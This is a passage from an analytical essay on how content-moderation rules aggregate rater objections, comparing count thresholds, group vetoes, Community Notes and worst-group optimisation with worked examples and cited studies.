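With 5 raters, a 20 percent threshold is the same as the any-rater rule. As the panel grows, the observed share of raters who object to a harmless item settles near its true value of 10 percent and reaches the threshold by chance less often. A larger panel also catches more harmful items. If each rater has a 40 percent chance of objecting to a harmful item, the 20 percent threshold blocks it 92 percent of the time with 5 raters and 98 percent with 20. More ratings therefore reduce both kinds of mistake under a fixed share, provided the threshold lies between the objection rates for harmless and harmful items. Under the any-rater rule, they reduce missed harm but increase wrong blocks.

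Keeping *k* at 1 while adding raters also raises the harm needed to justify blocking. With 5 raters, blocking on one objection makes sense if the harm to the objector is more than 4 times the average loss to the others. With 20 raters, it has to be more than 19 times that loss. The 350 DICES conversations have 104 ratings each, and if every rater had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a harmless reply, at least one would object 65 percent of the time. The problem is presumably worse with user flags, because everyone who sees a popular post can object.

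These figures depend on raters objecting independently. If everyone objected to the same tenth of items, the any-rater rule would block 10 percent of items at any panel size. Real ratings fall somewhere in between, so the table doesn't show what an any-of-five rule would block in practice. Finding out requires testing the rule on real ratings.

### One careless rater

A strict rule also gives a lot of power to its least reliable rater. Suppose five careful raters each object to 2 percent of harmless posts. The any-rater rule wrongly blocks about 10 percent of those posts. If someone who clicks "harmful" at random half the time replaces one of the five, the figure rises to 54 percent.

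Requiring two objections makes wrongful blocks much less common. Five careful raters then wrongly block 0.4 percent of harmless posts, and four careful raters plus the careless one wrongly block 4 percent. But requiring a second objection also misses more harmful posts when few people recognise the harm. If each of five raters has a 40 percent chance of spotting a coded insult, the any-rater rule catches it 92 percent of the time and the two-objection rule only 66 percent.

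The right number also depends on the panel. Exactly two of Post C's 20 raters objected, so a two-objection rule still removes it. If one objector had clicked by mistake, correcting that rating would keep the post up.

Requiring every rater to object is just as fragile in the other direction, because one careless "harmless" rating keeps a post up. If 20 raters each independently have a 95 percent chance of objecting to a flagrantly harmful post, all 20 will object only 36 percent of the time. Requiring at least 18 objections would block the post 92 percent of the time.

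An experiment from outside moderation shows a similar problem. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) simulated several parties voting on changes to a decision rule that they all used. When the labels contained errors, a mistaken party vetoed the correct change in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases, without any deliberate misuse of the veto. A two-of-three majority instead let through a change that harmed one party, because the two unaffected parties voted for it. The conflicts disappeared when a veto stood only if an independent tester had re-measured the disputed cases. However, the simulation guaranteed this result by giving the tester the true answers. When a platform sends lone objections to a second reviewer, that reviewer may be wrong.

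### Moving the threshold on real ratings

Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, measured how different thresholds would affect misleading news. They analysed 368 articles. Facebook's algorithms had flagged some as candidates for fact-checking, and the rest were popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites. Each article received 54 ratings from US crowd workers: 18 from liberals, 18 from conservatives and 18 from people who fitted neither category.

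Raters first searched for outside evidence about the article. They then scored how misleading it was and how harmful it would be for people to be misinformed about its topic. Finally, they chose which actions, if any, platforms should take: inform users with a "misleading" icon, reduce the article's reach by ranking it lower, or remove it. They could choose more than one.

Raters favored informing in 34 percent of ratings, reducing in 27 percent and removing in 12 percent. On 146 of the 368 articles, between 30 and 70 percent of raters wanted a label. A majority wanted to remove 12 articles, and more than 70 percent agreed on only one of them. Atreja and colleagues then varied the share of raters required for action. The table gives the number of articles affected, followed by the average percentage of raters who disagreed with the outcome.

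| Share required | Inform | Reduce | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 203 articles; 30.7% disagree | 157; 27.5% | 56; 14.5% |
| 33% | 169; 26.9% | 121; 23.3% | 37; 12.3% |
| 50% | 104; 23.6% | 70; 21.1% | 12; 11.1% |
| 67% | 63; 25.3% | 31; 22.8% | 3; 11.6% |
| 75% | 28; 29.1% | 17; 24.3% | 0; 11.9% |

Majority rule guarantees that disagreement is lowest at a threshold of one half for every action. Lowering the removal threshold from 50 to 25 percent removes 44 more articles and raises average disagreement by 3.4 percentage points. The increase is small because the average covers all 368 articles, and the decision changes on only 44 of them. The figures imply that, on average, about 64 percent of raters did not want those 44 removed. Those articles would include one from the satirical site The Babylon Bee that more than 30 percent of raters wanted removed.

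Raising the threshold to 75 percent means removing nothing, yet disagreement rises by less than one point. Counting disagreements makes a platform that never removes anything look almost as good as one that follows the majority, mainly because few people wanted most of these articles removed. The measure also treats every disagreement as equally important. If ignoring one person's wish for removal mattered three times as much as imposing an unwanted removal on another, the cost formula would set the threshold at 25 percent.

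Voting theory offers a loose parallel to these gradual trade-offs. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) examines a series of rules for elections with several candidates, and finds that moving along the series protects minorities better but slowly reduces overall welfare. (The *k* is not a number of objections.) The paper's idea of protection assumes that all members of a minority rank the same candidates last. The five members who object to post A agree in this way, but only one member objects to post C.

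The composition of the panel matters as well as the threshold. In the news data, a majority of liberals wanted to remove 15 articles and a majority of conservatives 22, compared with 12 for a majority of the whole panel. Some of the difference may be chance, since each group contributed only 18 ratings per article, but politics clearly contributed too. Liberal and conservative support for removal correlated at 0.91 across articles from politically neutral sources but only 0.55 across articles from pro-liberal sources. A less balanced panel could therefore remove different articles at the same 35 percent threshold.

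Atreja and colleagues point out that whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the danger. Requiring a supermajority to block a post protects a minority whose main risk is having its own speech blocked. A lower threshold makes more sense when false claims are inciting violence against a group. The default also matters, because a higher threshold would restrict more speech if a platform limited the spread of every post until enough raters approved its release.

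The study covers misleading news, and a rater can often check a news claim by searching for evidence. Raters were asked about the harm of being misinformed on a topic, but were not asked whether an article had hurt them. The study therefore does not estimate how much people would disagree about insults, or how well any threshold would protect the people insulted.

### Serious or widespread offence

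Intensity can separate posts that a count of objectors cannot. If only scores of 3 and 4 count as objections, post A has five objectors and the other posts have none, so any *k* from 1 to 5 blocks only post A, the insult. British advertising rules consider both number and intensity. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) bans ads that are likely to cause "serious or widespread offence", so strong offence to relatively few people can justify a ban, as can offence to many. Under the code, the ASA must consider the context, medium, audience, product and prevailing standards, and an ad may be distasteful without breaking the rule.

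The code sets no numerical threshold for widespread offence, and the number of complaints doesn't settle a case. According to the ASA's *Complaints and investigations*, a single complaint can be enough for action if there seems to be a problem under the rules, and the regulator tries not to let coordinated campaigns sway it. About 80 percent of complaints raise no issue under the rules. After a formal investigation, an independent council decides the case, voting if its members disagree, so one complaint can't ban an ad by itself.

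In 2025 two viewers complained about a television ad for Sanex shower gel. The ad showed black skin as itchy and cracked before use of the product, and white skin as smooth afterwards. The ASA accepted that the message was unintended and that some viewers might not notice it, but banned the ad as likely to cause serious offence. An earlier Booking.com campaign, which used "booking" in place of a swear word, drew 2,345 complaints. The ASA took no action because it thought that some viewers might find the wordplay distasteful, but that serious or widespread offence was unlikely.

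Ads that draw many complaints can also be removed. TravelMole's *Travel advert is second most complained about of all time* (2015) reports that 5,525 people complained about a Paddy Power ad offering bets on the outcome of the Oscar Pistorius murder trial, and that the regulator found serious offence and ordered its removal. The regulator still uses the serious offence test. Lewis Silkin's *ASA Takes A Firm Line On Harmful Stereotypes And Offensive Content* (2026) describes two recent rulings that found such offence. In one, the regulator concluded that an ad for a self-improvement app portrayed South Asian women as poor communicators.

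A good reason not to treat complaints as votes is that the ASA knows *k* but not *n*. It doesn't know how many people saw an ad without minding it, or how many were offended but didn't complain. Each year it receives around 30,000 complaints about some 20,000 ads, and most of the complaints are about misleading claims. In an older survey that the ASA published, 16 percent of adults had been personally offended by an ad in the previous year, which would be millions of people. Ipsos' *Public perceptions of harm and offence in UK advertising* explains that the ASA commissioned research on public opinion because its codes require judgments based on prevailing standards.

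Taylor Wessing's *Advertising Quarterly* (2025) counted 71 rulings between mid-August and mid-November 2025, arising from only 90 complaints, and the regulator upheld 94 percent in full. This rate doesn't show how often a few complaints about offence succeed, because the rulings also cover misleading claims and exclude the many cases that the regulator dismissed or settled informally.

The rules can also allow content that causes distress for a good reason. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the non-broadcast code, cites an Alzheimer's Society ad that distressed people affected by dementia. The regulator allowed the ad because it considered the message important enough to justify the distress. This resembles comparing total harm with total loss, except that the regulator judges the balance rather than adding up scores.

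A platform could imitate the test with two thresholds, for example by blocking a post if at least 3 of 20 raters give it a 4 or if at least 60 percent object. That rule would remove post A and keep B and C, but lowering the second threshold to 55 percent would also remove the joke. The first threshold relies on raters' scores to measure how serious the offence is, whereas the advertising regulator's council judges that for itself.

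## What if one offended group is enough?

An any-group rule blocks an item when the share of raters who object passes the threshold in at least one group, while an every-group rule blocks it only when the share passes in all groups. Both rules use each group's own share, *p_g*, so a small group counts as much as a large one and can block an item on its own under an any-group rule.

In the running example there are two groups: the five members of the group that the posts concern, and the fifteen other raters.

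| Share of objectors required within a group | Any-group rule blocks | Every-group rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15% | A, B and C | A |
| More than 50% | A and B | Nothing |
| At least 80% | A | Nothing |

With a majority threshold, the any-group rule blocks post A, the coded insult, because all five members object. It also blocks post B, the reclaimed joke, because 73 percent of the outsiders object, so people the joke isn't about prevent the group from sharing it. The every-group rule blocks nothing, because no post has a majority against it in both groups.

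No threshold on the number of objectors would remove the insult and keep the joke, but both group rules can. The any-group rule does so with a threshold of 80 percent, and the every-group rule with a threshold of 15 percent. Both results depend on a single rater. If one more outsider had objected to the joke, the outsiders' share would have reached 80 percent and the any-group rule would have removed the joke too. If one fewer outsider had recognised the insult, their share would have fallen to 13 percent and the every-group rule would have kept the insult.

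The any-group rule lets any single group veto leaving an item up, while the every-group rule lets any single group veto taking it down. The overall share *p* lies between the lowest and highest group shares, so at the same threshold the any-group rule blocks everything that a count of all raters would block, and often more. The every-group rule blocks only items that the overall count would also block. Adding another group can only increase what the any-group rule blocks and reduce what the every-group rule blocks.

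### Chance majorities in small groups

Suppose that 30 percent of the people in every group would object to a post, so no group has a real majority against it. If a platform asks five people from one group, at least three of them will object 16 percent of the time. If it asks five people from each of ten groups, and the groups' answers are independent, the chance that at least one group shows a majority is

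1 − (1 − 0.163)^10 = 0.83

The any-group rule would therefore block this post 83 percent of the time, although most people in every group don't object to it. Under the every-group rule, a post that 70 percent of every group objected to would usually stay up, because all ten samples would show a majority objecting only 17 percent of the time.

The obvious remedy is to ask more people. The table shows the chance of a false majority when 30 percent of each group objects.

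| Raters per group | In one group | In at least one of 10 groups | In at least one of 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 83% | 99.5% |
| 15 | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 25 | 2% | 16% | 41% |

Ten separate groups of 25 raters require 250 ratings per item, far more than most annotation projects collect. Real groups overlap, since one person can be a woman, a Millennial and a Latina. Because that person's rating counts in several groups, fewer ratings are needed, and false majorities are usually somewhat less common than in the table.

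A second remedy is to block only when the platform can be confident that most of a group objects. With five raters, all five must object to meet the usual 5 percent standard of statistical significance. If exactly half of the group objected, all five raters would object 3 percent of the time, but four or more would object 19 percent of the time. Checking ten groups calls for a stricter standard because each check is another chance of a false alarm. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) applies Holm's correction when testing several groups of annotators at once. For ten groups, the correction would start at 0.5 percent, a standard that even five unanimous raters can't meet. With 25 raters per group, 20 would have to object. A group in which 90 percent of people object would then trigger the rule 97 percent of the time, but a group in which 70 percent object would trigger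 it only 19 percent of the time, so avoiding false alarms would mean missing many real majorities.

The third remedy, partial pooling, moves each group's result toward the result for all raters, and moves small groups furthest:

adjusted share = (*n_g* × *p_g* + *m* × *p*) / (*n_g* + *m*)

Here *m* is the number of raters that the overall result counts as. Suppose *m* is 10 and three of a group's five raters object to a post that 30 percent of all raters object to. The adjustment lowers the group's share from 60 to 40 percent, so a majority threshold no longer blocks the post. For post A, the members' share falls from 100 to 60 percent, which is still enough to block it.

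But suppose the panel had 50 raters and the five members were the only ones who recognised the insult. The overall share would be 10 percent, the members' adjusted share would be 40 percent, and the insult would stay up. Partial pooling is least helpful when outsiders miss a harm entirely, which is also when a group veto matters most. Statisticians normally choose *m* based on how much groups differed on earlier items. If groups rarely differ, *m* will be large, and the members' ratings of a rare coded insult will have little effect on their adjusted share.

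A platform can't solve the problem by combining a group's ratings of several posts, either. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out that disagreements can run in opposite directions and cancel out. In the running example, members and outsiders disagree sharply about both post A and post B, but across the two posts members object 50 percent of the time and outsiders 47 percent, so the groups look almost identical.

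### How often one group objects alone

An any-group rule changes decisions only when a group objects to something that the other raters accept. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this happens with AI-generated images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image that a model produced from it. The researchers drew these pairs from a public collection of images that people had submitted as unsafe, and favoured those on which trained safety reviewers had disagreed. The results therefore describe difficult cases rather than ordinary image requests.

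Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 raters living in the United States or the United Kingdom, with similar numbers from each of 30 combinations of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Each rater judged about 50 pairs, so every pair got about 32 ratings, roughly one from each combination. Raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they personally found each pair and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The first question is closer to a report of harm than the questions in DICES or PluriHarms.

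Groups differed more when raters scored harm to themselves than when they scored harm to others. Black raters gave harm to themselves an average score of 1.20, and White raters gave it 0.77. For harm to others, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15. A platform that asks raters to predict other people's reactions may therefore miss some of the disagreement that a group rule is supposed to detect.

To imitate an ordinary safety review, Rastogi and colleagues drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether only one average crossed a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and kept the pairs on which the two sides differed in at least half of the repetitions. The differences were clearest among the 450 pairs in the "bias" category, which covers hateful and stereotyped images. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 pairs that the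 remaining raters did not, or about 5 to 6 percent of the category. The pattern was weaker and reversed for White raters, who did not flag 17 pairs that the others flagged. In each category, women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that men did not.

Based on these numbers, giving any one ethnic group a veto would probably change a modest share of decisions about difficult images. Giving several groups vetoes would change more, though the groups may have flagged some of the same pairs. The simulation compares average scores, so an any-group rule that counts objectors could give different results.

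Some of the differences are probably due to chance. Each pair received about 32 ratings across five ethnic groups, so each group supplied only about six. Repeatedly drawing five of those six mostly reuses the same people, so it can't show whether another six people from the group would have agreed with them. Comparing the results with those for randomly formed groups of the same size would help separate real group differences from chance.

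A second measure in the study gives some support to this suspicion. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12, and Gen Z Black raters scored highest, at almost 1.4. After a correction for multiple testing, only the results for Black raters as a whole and two younger subgroups of Black raters were statistically significant. Latinx raters scored 0.99, so they agreed with one another about as much as with outsiders, yet they have two dozen or more pairs of their own in the simulation. They may share a view of a small class of images, or many of those pairs may be due to sampling chance.

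Trained reviewers and automated filters don't look like a good substitute for asking the groups. The collection's policy-trained reviewers and two safety classifiers all judged 307 of the 450 bias pairs safe. All three often missed harm in this category when measured against the diverse panel's most common score.

The study also shows that group labels can be imprecise. Its "East Asian" category included people whom the recruitment platform listed as Middle Eastern, and its "South Asian" category included Southeast Asians. Under an any-group rule, people in a combined category would share one veto, even if a post insulted only some of them.

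Some disagreement may not follow group lines. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measured polarization, meaning how far an item's ratings form two separate peaks instead of one. In two datasets with about five annotators per comment, they checked every possible group of at least three annotators. For many comments, every group was polarized. They call this inherent polarization, because no characteristic of the annotators who took part, known or unknown, can account for it.

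They found none in the DICES conversations, which have far more raters. They explain this by saying that the relevant group may be missing when only five people rate a comment. Alternatively, the measure may be unreliable with so few ratings. On a five-point scale, a group that gives two 1s and a 3 counts as polarized only because nobody chose 2. When an item has dozens of raters, it is easy to find three who agree, whatever the reason. The result is therefore good evidence that five ratings per item are too few to explain a disagreement, but weaker evidence that the disagreement is unrelated to group membership.

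Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found that race and gender were linked to polarization in several of their datasets. Their formula is inconsistent with their explanation of what a positive score means, so the link is more reliable than its direction. They conclude that about 20 annotators per item are enough to attribute polarization to groups across a whole dataset, but acknowledge that their method can't identify which comments are responsible. A platform using an any-group rule has to decide about individual comments, which takes many more ratings.

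### Which groups should have a veto?

The simplest restriction is to give a veto only to the group that an item targets. With a majority threshold, this rule handles all three example posts correctly. All five members of the targeted group object to the insult, none objects to the joke, and only one objects to the policy criticism. The rule also makes a chance majority much less likely, because the platform checks one group instead of ten. With five raters per group and a true objection rate of 30 percent, the risk falls from 83 percent to 16 percent.

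This rule is difficult to apply because somebody has to identify the target first. A reviewer who doesn't understand a coded insult may never send it to the group it targets. Some posts also concern two groups, as when a religious speaker condemns gay relationships and each side considers the other's words an attack.

Extending the veto to every demographic group avoids these judgments, but it gives the outsiders' dislike of post B the same weight as the members' reaction to post A. Several philosophers of law have argued that these two kinds of reaction should be treated differently. They were writing about criminal punishment, which is far more severe than removing a post, so a platform might reasonably act on less serious offence. But their reasons for giving some kinds of offence more weight than others still apply.

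The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in his 1985 book *Offense to Others* that the law may sometimes prohibit conduct because it offends people, even if it doesn't harm them. His test, as Brubaker explains in a 1986 review of the same title, weighs the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Seriousness depends on how strong the offence is, how easily people can avoid it, and whether they chose to expose themselves to it. Reasonableness depends on the conduct's importance to the person doing it, its value to society, the alternatives available, and whether the motive is malicious.

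How widely people share the offence matters too. Feinberg thought a ban could be reasonable even when people's sensibilities were unreasonable, if the offence was intense, "virtually everyone" would predictably take it, and the conduct had hardly any value. This is close to an every-group rule with a high threshold. If only one group were offended, its case for a ban would have to rest on the other factors, such as malice or how hard the insult was to avoid.

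Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, argue that Feinberg's test still relies too much on people's dislikes. If enough people found begging sufficiently irritating, the test could justify a ban, even though beggars may have no other way to live. In their view, people who object to conduct as offensive need a reason beyond their dislike of it. A stranger's garish orange tie may irritate somebody, but wearing it wrongs nobody. A demeaning insult does wrong its target, because people have a claim, based on human dignity, not to be treated with deliberate contempt. To be a wrong of this kind, the conduct itself must be insulting, for instance because the speaker intends it, and others understand it, as grossly derogatory. It isn't enough that someone feels insulted.

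This distinction separates posts A and B better than the share of people who object to each. Post A demeans the group's members, while post B contains a word that outsiders dislike but demeans neither those outsiders nor the people who tell the joke. To apply it, a platform would have to ask raters whom a post demeans and how, as well as how harmful it is. It would also need someone to assess the answers, since an outsider who misread the joke might sincerely say that it demeans the group.

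Cohen-Almagor (2020), in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously*, makes a stronger case for protecting targeted groups. His central example is a Nazi party's 1977 plan to assemble in Skokie, a Chicago suburb where hundreds of Holocaust survivors lived. The courts sided with the Nazis on free-speech grounds. Cohen-Almagor thinks the courts were wrong, because the survivors could only confront the swastika or hide at home, knowing that Nazis were marching nearby. He would restrict speech that causes profound and direct damage to a target group's sensibilities and undermines its dignity, especially when the speaker intends this and the group can't avoid it. Judges would also consider the content and manner of the speech, and how long, intensely and often it offends.

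Cohen-Almagor doesn't extend this protection to every offended group. A mixed-race couple holding hands may offend racists, but he gives that offence no weight because it comes from denying other people equal respect. His answer is plausible, but it means a platform can't just measure *p_g* and compare it with a threshold, because someone also has to judge why the group objects.

This problem is most acute for political and religious groups, because they are partly united by beliefs that other people must be free to criticise. Suppose the panel also recorded political views, and the two people who objected to post C, the policy criticism, were among only three supporters of the policy. An any-group rule with a majority threshold would then remove ordinary political criticism, because two-thirds of that group objected. Excluding such groups entirely would go too far, because people also use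 religion and politics to demean others. Simester and von Hirsch's distinction is more useful here than a list of eligible groups. It separates criticising a belief, such as by calling a religion's teaching false, from demeaning people, such as by calling its followers vermin.

### The heckler's veto

The main objection to group vetoes is usually called the "heckler's veto", a term from American free-speech law for cases in which the authorities silence a speaker because of how opponents react or may react. Under an any-group rule, a group can have speech removed by taking offence, or by pretending to. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a similar worry about banning acts because people are distressed merely by knowing about them. As Brubaker recounts, Hart warned that people would be free to do only things "to which no one seriously objects".

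Feinberg replies that people who are upset merely to know that an act takes place are usually complaining that it is immoral, not that it intrudes on them. His kind of liberal doesn't accept immorality alone as grounds for a ban, so he gives this offence little weight. He makes an exception where the offence is also personal, as when a widow learns that her husband's body is being destroyed in an experiment. An insult aimed at a group is arguably personal to its members in a similar way, which would support their veto over post A but not the outsiders' veto over post B. Brubaker objects that Feinberg's reply will persuade only people who already share his liberalism.

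How a platform chooses raters also matters. People choose whether to flag a post, so its opponents can organise a campaign to flag it. They have far less control over a random sample that the platform draws from each group. But sampling only helps against people who pretend to be offended or who turn out in unusual numbers. If most of a group sincerely wants to suppress a legitimate view, a random sample will accurately reflect that, and the platform will still need a reason not to suppress it.

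Restricting offensive conduct may also make people take offence more often, as Simpson (2018) argues in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*. He distinguishes an immediate feeling of aversion from the lasting offence that develops as a person dwells on the event. For example, a woman who unexpectedly sees a naked stranger may soon forget it if his clothes tore by accident, but keep dwelling on it if he exposed himself deliberately. Lasting offence depends on how people interpret an event, so social rules could influence it.

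If Simpson is right, *p_g* could rise after a platform adopted an any-group rule, because users would learn which reactions get posts removed. He presents this effect as a conjecture, supported by argument but not measurement. Like exaggerated scores, it seems more likely among users who flag posts than among paid raters. Simpson is particularly concerned with conflicts like those over the Danish cartoons and *Charlie Hebdo*, in which the offended people belonged to religious minorities. He argues that people can be reluctant to regulate without being indifferent to those groups' position in society.

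### Requiring agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, uses something close to an every-group rule. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts that may be misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Raters don't have to declare a political party or any other group, because the algorithm infers their viewpoints from how they rated other notes.

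Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the calculation. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

rating = *μ* + *i_u* + *i_n* + *f_u* × *f_n*

In this formula, *μ* is the general tendency to give favourable ratings, *i_u* is how lenient the user is, and *i_n* is how helpful the note is. The last term, the user's viewpoint multiplied by the note's slant, is positive when the two match and negative when they are opposed. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, and publishes a note if *i_n* is above 0.4 and the note's slant is smaller than 0.5 in either direction.

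For example, suppose *μ* is 0.17, two raters of average leniency have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and a note has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a slant of 0.7. The model predicts ratings of 0.97 from the first rater and −0.43 from the second, in practice "helpful" and "not helpful". The algorithm attributes the first rater's approval to shared politics and doesn't publish the note. A note with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.1 has predicted ratings of 0.77 and 0.57. Both count as "helpful", so the algorithm publishes it.

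A platform could use the same method to block posts that people with opposing views agree are harmful. This would probably protect post C, because criticism of a policy mainly upsets the policy's supporters. It would do less for the people post A insults. The current algorithm places everyone on a single scale, which may capture a country's main political division but not the difference between a small ethnic group and everyone else. Even with a better scale, post A would stay up if outsiders didn't recognise the insult. Doing nothing when people disagree is also a safer default for notes than for abuse, since an unpublished note leaves a post without context, while an unblocked insult stays visible to the people it targets.

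Requiring agreement makes action rare. Truong and colleagues cite figures that X published 8.3 percent of submitted notes between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Meta, which uses the same core algorithm, published about 6 percent. Some unpublished notes are presumably bad, so these figures alone don't show how many good notes the algorithm rejects.

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated notes and raters whose true characteristics they knew. When each of 2,000 raters judged every one of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes unpublished. They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as thinly and unevenly as they are on X. Even with honest, unpolarized raters, the algorithm failed to publish roughly 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes. That share rose above 80 percent when raters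 varied greatly in leniency. Much of the failure to publish helpful notes therefore comes from having too few ratings per note, just as small samples make group majorities unreliable.

Dishonest raters made the results much worse in one set of simulations, where they independently gave low ratings to helpful notes. When they made up about 12 percent of all raters and always did this, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The algorithm normally excludes people whose ratings match its own decisions less than two-thirds of the time. With enough dishonest raters, those decisions began to reflect their ratings, so the algorithm stopped excluding them.

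A coordinated group can also target one side's notes. Truong and colleagues had some raters mark down only the helpful notes with a particular slant. The attack began to hurt those notes once the attackers were about 5 percent of raters. At about 20 percent, the algorithm published none of the targeted side's helpful notes and treated the other side's notes much as before. When honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate notes from one side, as few as 5 percent of raters could suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes.

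The simulated attackers always knew which notes were truly helpful enough to publish, an advantage real attackers wouldn't have. But real attackers could concentrate on the notes that matter most to them, instead of rating whichever notes they received, as the simulated attackers did. The percentages are therefore rough estimates of how many people an attack on X would need.

On a small panel, even fewer people can decide the outcome. If a platform asks five people from each of ten groups and uses a majority threshold within each group, three people in one group, or 6 percent of the panel, can have any post removed under the any-group rule or keep any post up under the every-group rule.

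## What does it mean to decide for the worst-off group?

The worst-group rule compares what each possible action would cost each group, then picks the action whose largest cost to any group is smallest. Let *L_g*(*a*) be the average cost of action *a* to a member of group *g*. The rule chooses the action that minimises

max over *g* of *L_g*(*a*)

Because this formula averages within groups, a group of five people can count as much as a group of fifteen, as it can under an any-group rule. But an any-group rule counts only objections to leaving a post up, while this formula can also include what people lose when the post comes down. The result depends heavily on whether a platform includes those losses.

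### Counting only the harm of leaving a post up

Suppose a platform takes the harm ratings as the cost of leaving a post up and treats removal as free. The rule would then remove every post that received even one score above 0. To avoid this, the platform can assume that removal costs every group the same fixed amount *t*. The rule then blocks a post when

max over *g* of the mean score in *g* > *t*

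This is an any-group rule that uses average severity instead of the share of objectors. Members of the group give post A, the coded insult, an average of 4, and the others give it 0.4. Members give post B, the reclaimed joke, an average of 0, and the others give it 1.47. With a cut-off of 1.2, the rule blocks both. When the platform averaged over everyone, the same cut-off gave the right answer on all three posts, because the members' zeros lowered the joke's score to 1.1.

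Raising the cut-off to 2 would keep the joke up, but only because the outsiders disliked it mildly. If the eleven objectors had each given it a 4, their group's average would have been 2.93 and the joke would still have been removed.

### Adding the cost of removal

Suppose that if the joke were removed, each member would lose 3 points and each outsider 0.5, and that if the insult were removed, the members would lose nothing and each outsider would lose 1 point.

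| Action | Cost to members | Cost to others | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep post A | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Block post A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep post B | 0 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Block post B | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

The rule now blocks the insult and keeps the joke. It would keep the joke as long as the members each lost more than 1.47 points from its removal, and it would keep the insult only if some group lost more than 4 points, the top of the scale, from its removal. The formula is the same one that blocked the joke before, and the only change is that the loss from removal now differs between groups.

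Those removal costs are invented, and studies of harm ratings seldom collect real ones. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset of 40,000 ratings split equally between members of targeted groups and outsiders, asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targets. Chen and Lee collected judgments about removal, but these were yes/no answers about whether a comment should go. They then measured how much of the toxicity each group perceives would disappear under different moderator teams. This is a measure of harm to groups of people, but it covers only one side of the decision, and a team that deleted every comment would get a perfect score. (A later section looks at who bears the costs of removal.)

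A platform could also ask raters how much they would mind if the post were removed. It would then have to assume that 3 points of lost speech are as bad as 3 points of insult, and raters who knew the rule would have a reason to exaggerate both answers. Small groups' averages would also be noisy, so taking the maximum would tend to select a group whose average is too high by chance.

### Training a model for its worst group

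Researchers use the same formula to train models. Ordinary training reduces a model's average error, or loss, over all examples, so a model can do well overall while failing on a rare kind of example. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, tries to minimise the largest average loss in any group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical algorithm for it, which works roughly as follows:

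1. Give every group a weight, for example an equal one.
2. Measure the model's loss on examples from each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by *e*^(*η* × loss), where *η* is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model, counting each example in proportion to its group's weight, and return to step 2.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and *η* is 0.5. After one round, the weights are 40 and 60 percent. If the losses stay the same, the weights are 31 and 69 percent after the second round. The second group's weight stops growing once the model has the same loss on both groups.

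Group DRO can fail when a large model memorises its training examples, because every group's training loss then falls close to zero and the group weights have nothing left to correct. When Sagawa and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs, group DRO and ordinary training both got 41.1 percent of the worst group right on new photographs. When they stopped training early, before the model could memorise the examples, group DRO got 88.3 percent right and ordinary training got 25.0 percent. Average accuracy was about 3 points lower with group DRO.

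A softer method, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages the loss over the worst fraction of cases and doesn't require dividing them into groups. If ten comments have losses of 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 and five zeros, the overall average is 1, the average of the worst half is 2, and the worst tenth has a loss of 4. The chosen fraction therefore determines how far training departs from the ordinary average.

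Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, combined group DRO with disagreeing labels. They used two datasets, one of questions to chatbots and one of chatbot replies, and each item had labels from three people and three language models. Their method alternates between training a classifier on soft labels, which give some annotators more weight than others, and adjusting those weights. The adjustments aim to reduce the classifier's loss on the worst group in a set of 1,000 items with verified answers. Items belong to the same group if they share a topic and a correct label.

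| Training method | Questions: average / worst group | Replies: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 73.8% / 66.6% | 79.2% / 59.6% |
| Majority labels with group DRO | 74.9% / 68.2% | 79.8% / 62.3% |
| Soft labels, every vote equal | 74.8% / 67.7% | 85.5% / 62.6% |
| Weighted soft labels with CVaR | 75.8% / 66.7% | 86.7% / 68.3% |
| Weighted soft labels with group DRO | 78.4% / 69.4% | 89.8% / 77.8% |

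The full method did best on every measure, and on replies it improved worst-group accuracy by 18 points over majority labels. Adding group DRO to majority labels helped much less. Some of the gain probably comes from the verified answers, which the majority-label methods didn't use to weigh annotators. On replies, a classifier trained with group DRO on only the 1,000 verified items reached 67.1 percent on its worst group, higher than group DRO with majority labels reached on a training set 28 times as large. Cheng and colleagues also assume that every item has one correct label and that at least one annotator chose it, so their method learns which annotators to trust and doesn't balance competing standards.

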